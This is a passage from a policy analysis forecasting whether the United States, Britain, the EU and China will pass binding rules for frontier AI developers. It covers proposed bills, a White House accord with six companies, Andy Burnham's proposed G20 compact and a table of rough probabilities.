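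The most useful of these signals has been who must still act before a proposal becomes law. A full draft is less reliable, since Canada's AI bill and the EU's AI liability directive were both fully drafted and still failed. Missed dates can also mislead. The Commission proposed the AI Act 13 months late, and it still became law.

Readers can also ask what steps a government would take next if it meant what it said, starting with the easiest. In Britain, for example, the missing consultation on frontier AI was a better clue than ministers' statements of commitment.

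### What the White House asked Congress for

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which Trump had asked for in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. The framework makes more than two dozen recommendations in seven sections (SiliconANGLE, *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation*, 2026). Most begin with "Congress should" (full text in AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

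The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development. States could keep general laws that prevent fraud or protect children and consumers. The White House also wants Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry standards instead of creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

The strictest duties in the framework apply to services that children are likely to use. Companies would have to check users' ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The White House's only recommendation on frontier models is that national security agencies understand them well enough to plan for any dangers, partly by consulting developers. None of the recommendations would require developers to test models or report incidents.

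The framework is a weak signal of new law because it has no bill text and both houses of Congress would have to act. The White House looked forward to advancing matching legislation within a few months, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but Congress had passed no such statute by December. The framework does make it more likely that Trump would sign a law protecting children from AI services and resist any bill that sets up a new regulator.

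Even that may be out of date, because the administration's approach to frontier models changed within three months. In June, Trump asked companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls this a major shift and reports that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier version of the order, inspired partly by Anthropic's Mythos model. It was not clear from the March framework whether Trump would accept duties on frontier developers in exchange for overriding state laws, and it is still unclear.

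The best evidence would be a statement of administration policy, the formal notice in which the White House tells Congress whether it supports a bill. A notice supporting duties on frontier developers would be much stronger evidence than another framework.

### Three bills and a new Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. In March the White House had asked for the opposite on both the new regulator and the state laws.

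| Proposal | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, Democrat | No binding federal safety standards; independent organisations check models |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

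The FRONTIER Act's history shows how hard it is to keep both parties behind one text. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules.

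Trahan's revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Republicans may support duties on developers only if the same bill limits state laws. If so, fewer Republicans will support a bill that contains only the duties.

Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The December texts are best read as drafts for the new Congress.

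Their chances should improve in January, because Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills the House and Senate debate. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, and only a few percent of all bills become law.

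Democrats will still need Republican support, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and Trump could veto whatever passes. As Hashim and colleagues point out, the SAFE AI Act's one Republican backer is only a start.

The election therefore makes hearings and a House vote on frontier AI more likely in 2027, and a statute that mainly overrides state laws less likely. It is still unclear whether enough Republican senators would vote for a bill that doesn't override state laws. Several Republican cosponsors in the Senate would be better evidence of a coming law than a large Democratic majority in the House. A frontier AI provision in the annual defence bill would be another sign, since the law on AI research passed as part of that bill in 2021.

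### The accord with six companies

Meanwhile, the Trump administration announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September. The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump then announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

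The September accord had no deadlines, but in December the task force agreed on some with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January it will set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

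This promise is unusually easy to check because it has dates and named companies and doesn't require Congress to act. But the companies can break it without penalty, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord makes it likely that outside auditors will start work, but it doesn't settle what they may see or whether anyone will publish their findings. A published audit that criticised a company would be much stronger evidence of real oversight than six signed contracts.

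The record is mixed on whether voluntary promises lead to law. In the EU, voluntary sandboxes later became compulsory for member states. Australia's government published a voluntary standard nearly identical to its planned mandatory rules, then dropped the mandatory version. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests one route from the accord to a statute. It is just as plausible that no statute will follow, because an administration can use signed commitments as an argument against legislating.

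### Britain: international principles before a bill

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, set out four principles for frontier AI on 30 November at the Commons Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers. He said that people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers must be open about risks and incidents, that independent experts should check developers' work, and that AI should serve the public good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the companies. He also sent the committee a letter on AI that day, published as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

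Burnham was responding partly to *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In a passage he read out, the institute's two directors said they believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on these principles. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also announces a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over as chair. The statement mentions a cyber security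 bill but no AI bill.

When a committee member asked Burnham about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the government has no timetable for a bill. Ten days earlier, the government had stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

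Ministers have linked British law to international agreement before, with poor results. Twycross (2025), then a minister, wrote to another peer in July that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but that it "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". Less than four months later, ministers stopped committing to a bill. Putting international principles first can be a sincere plan, since a British law alone would have little effect on American developers. But it also gives ministers a reason to wait for as long as other countries disagree.

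Events since the summer also make a bill look less likely. At the Labour Party conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) said Narayan was overstating this, since a developer who trains on unlicensed work mainly risks a civil lawsuit. The government also declined to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligence (AI that could surpass human control), although more than 70 MPs and peers asked it to (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

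The best reason to expect more this time is that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has taken up the subject himself, after an incident that affected the public. A cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in November forced services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports him admitting that the world could not wait for the G20 summit in November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Burnham's timetable could change dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

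An incident like this makes new cyber security rules more likely than duties on AI developers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is already in progress and would let the government add requirements later. Labour's ban on making sexual deepfakes also became law as part of a bill on other matters. Burnham accepts that the cyber bill does not fully deal with AI, so an amendment covering frontier developers would be strong evidence that he had decided not to wait for other countries.

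### Can the G20 agree on a Manchester Compact?

Burnham needs other governments for the compact, but on 2 September all G20 members endorsed an opposing approach in non-binding principles proposed by the United States. The principles call for sector-by-sector rules and no new regulatory bodies for AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that they also favour rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical ones. Burnham's main worry, losing control of an AI that improves itself, would count as hypothetical because it has not happened yet.

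Later that month Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Hours later, Burnham called there for a single set of global principles (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Yet within weeks Trump's government was working with companies on commitments that now include outside auditors. The two governments may therefore agree more than their speeches suggest, as long as the measures are voluntary.

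A non-binding compact is quite likely to result. It is much less clear whether the United States and China would let independent experts check their companies, or whether Britain would then pass a law. The compact would look more likely if the United States and China backed a draft text, and a British law would look more likely if the government opened a consultation or included a named bill in the next King's Speech.

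Burnham could also take the easier step of signing a declaration led by Finland. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory requirements before release, and Britain had not signed it by 22 September, according to Wingate (2026) in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Burnham now endorses human control, and signing would show that he also accepts mandatory rules.

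### China and the European Union

A Chinese planning official renewed the promise of a general AI law on 3 November, but the law has no date or official draft. According to an October report in Caixin, scholars at Zhejiang University published their own proposed text, but scholars have done this for years without moving the law forward. The official's promise makes it likely that work will continue and that agencies will keep issuing narrower rules. It gives little indication of whether a general law would put special duties on frontier developers. The clearest next sign will be AI's position in the 2027 legislative plans, which should appear in the spring if officials follow the 2026 timetable.

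The European Union differs because its rules for frontier developers are already in force. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August, and by early December it was assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during testing. Enforcement requires no new legislation, and changing the law would take the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. They postponed other parts of the AI Act in July but left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged.

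Nobody outside the Commission can be sure whether it will open a formal case, or whether the act's research exemption covers what happened. Formal proceedings would be stronger evidence than another request for information, and a fine upheld in court would be stronger still. For a frontier developer planning for its legal duties in 2027, the EU's existing powers deserve more attention than any bill in Washington or London.

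### Forecasts that someone can check later

An outlook is more useful if it includes events and dates that readers can check later. The chances in the table are rough judgements based on the record since 2017 and the state of each proposal in early December 2026.

| Event | Deadline | Rough chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission opens a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic | End of March 2027 | 60% | It can act alone, and a news report expected a decision soon |
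| All six companies in the American accord publicly confirm that they have hired an auditor | End of January 2027 | 50% | Each can easily do so, but all six must |
| G20 leaders endorse a text on AI safety | End of November 2027 | 65% | It need not bind anyone |
| The British government introduces a bill with duties on frontier developers | End of 2027 | 20% | No consultation or timetable |
| The United States enacts binding duties on frontier developers | End of 2027 | 15% | Needs Republican votes and probably the president |
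| China's legislature begins reviewing a general AI law | End of 2027 | 15% | No official draft |

The American figure of 14 per cent is the product of three assumed probabilities. The House has a 60 per cent chance of passing such a bill by the deadline, the Senate then has a 40 per cent chance of agreeing, and Trump then has a 60 per cent chance of signing. If a serious incident raised these to 80, 70 and 80 per cent, the result would be 45 per cent. One such incident could therefore change the forecast more than several new bills would.

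The accord row shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If each of the six companies had a 90 per cent chance of confirming its auditor in time, independently of the others, the chance that all six did so would be 53 per cent.

Prediction markets and published forecasts are a useful check on estimates like these, but only if they concern the same event. A market on whether Congress will pass "AI legislation" might pay out on a law about children's chatbots, which Trump has already asked for. A price of 50 per cent in that market would be consistent with a 15 per cent chance of duties on frontier developers. The deadline also matters, because a bill that fails in 2027 could still pass before the new Congress ends in January 2029.

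### Why the record may mislead

All of these numbers rest on very few cases. About six announced national or EU-wide attempts to put duties on AI developers have a known outcome. Those in the EU, South Korea and the United States succeeded, although Trump later cancelled the American one, and those in Britain, Canada and Australia failed. Even if the six were a random sample of all such attempts, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. They aren't a random sample, because the countries watched and copied each other.

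Because frontier AI is changing so quickly, governments also have less time to act than those in that record did. South Korea's general law took five years from its first announcement, and the AI Act took almost as long from von der Leyen's pledge. In the United States, official policy on frontier models moved in nine months from the March framework to the June order, a licence requirement, the September accord and the December deadlines. A forecaster who relied on the older lead times would probably expect governments to act later than they will, at least where they can use existing powers.

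Legislatures may also speed up, since Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since he took office. But their laws could still take effect late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, a month after Americans elect Trump's successor.
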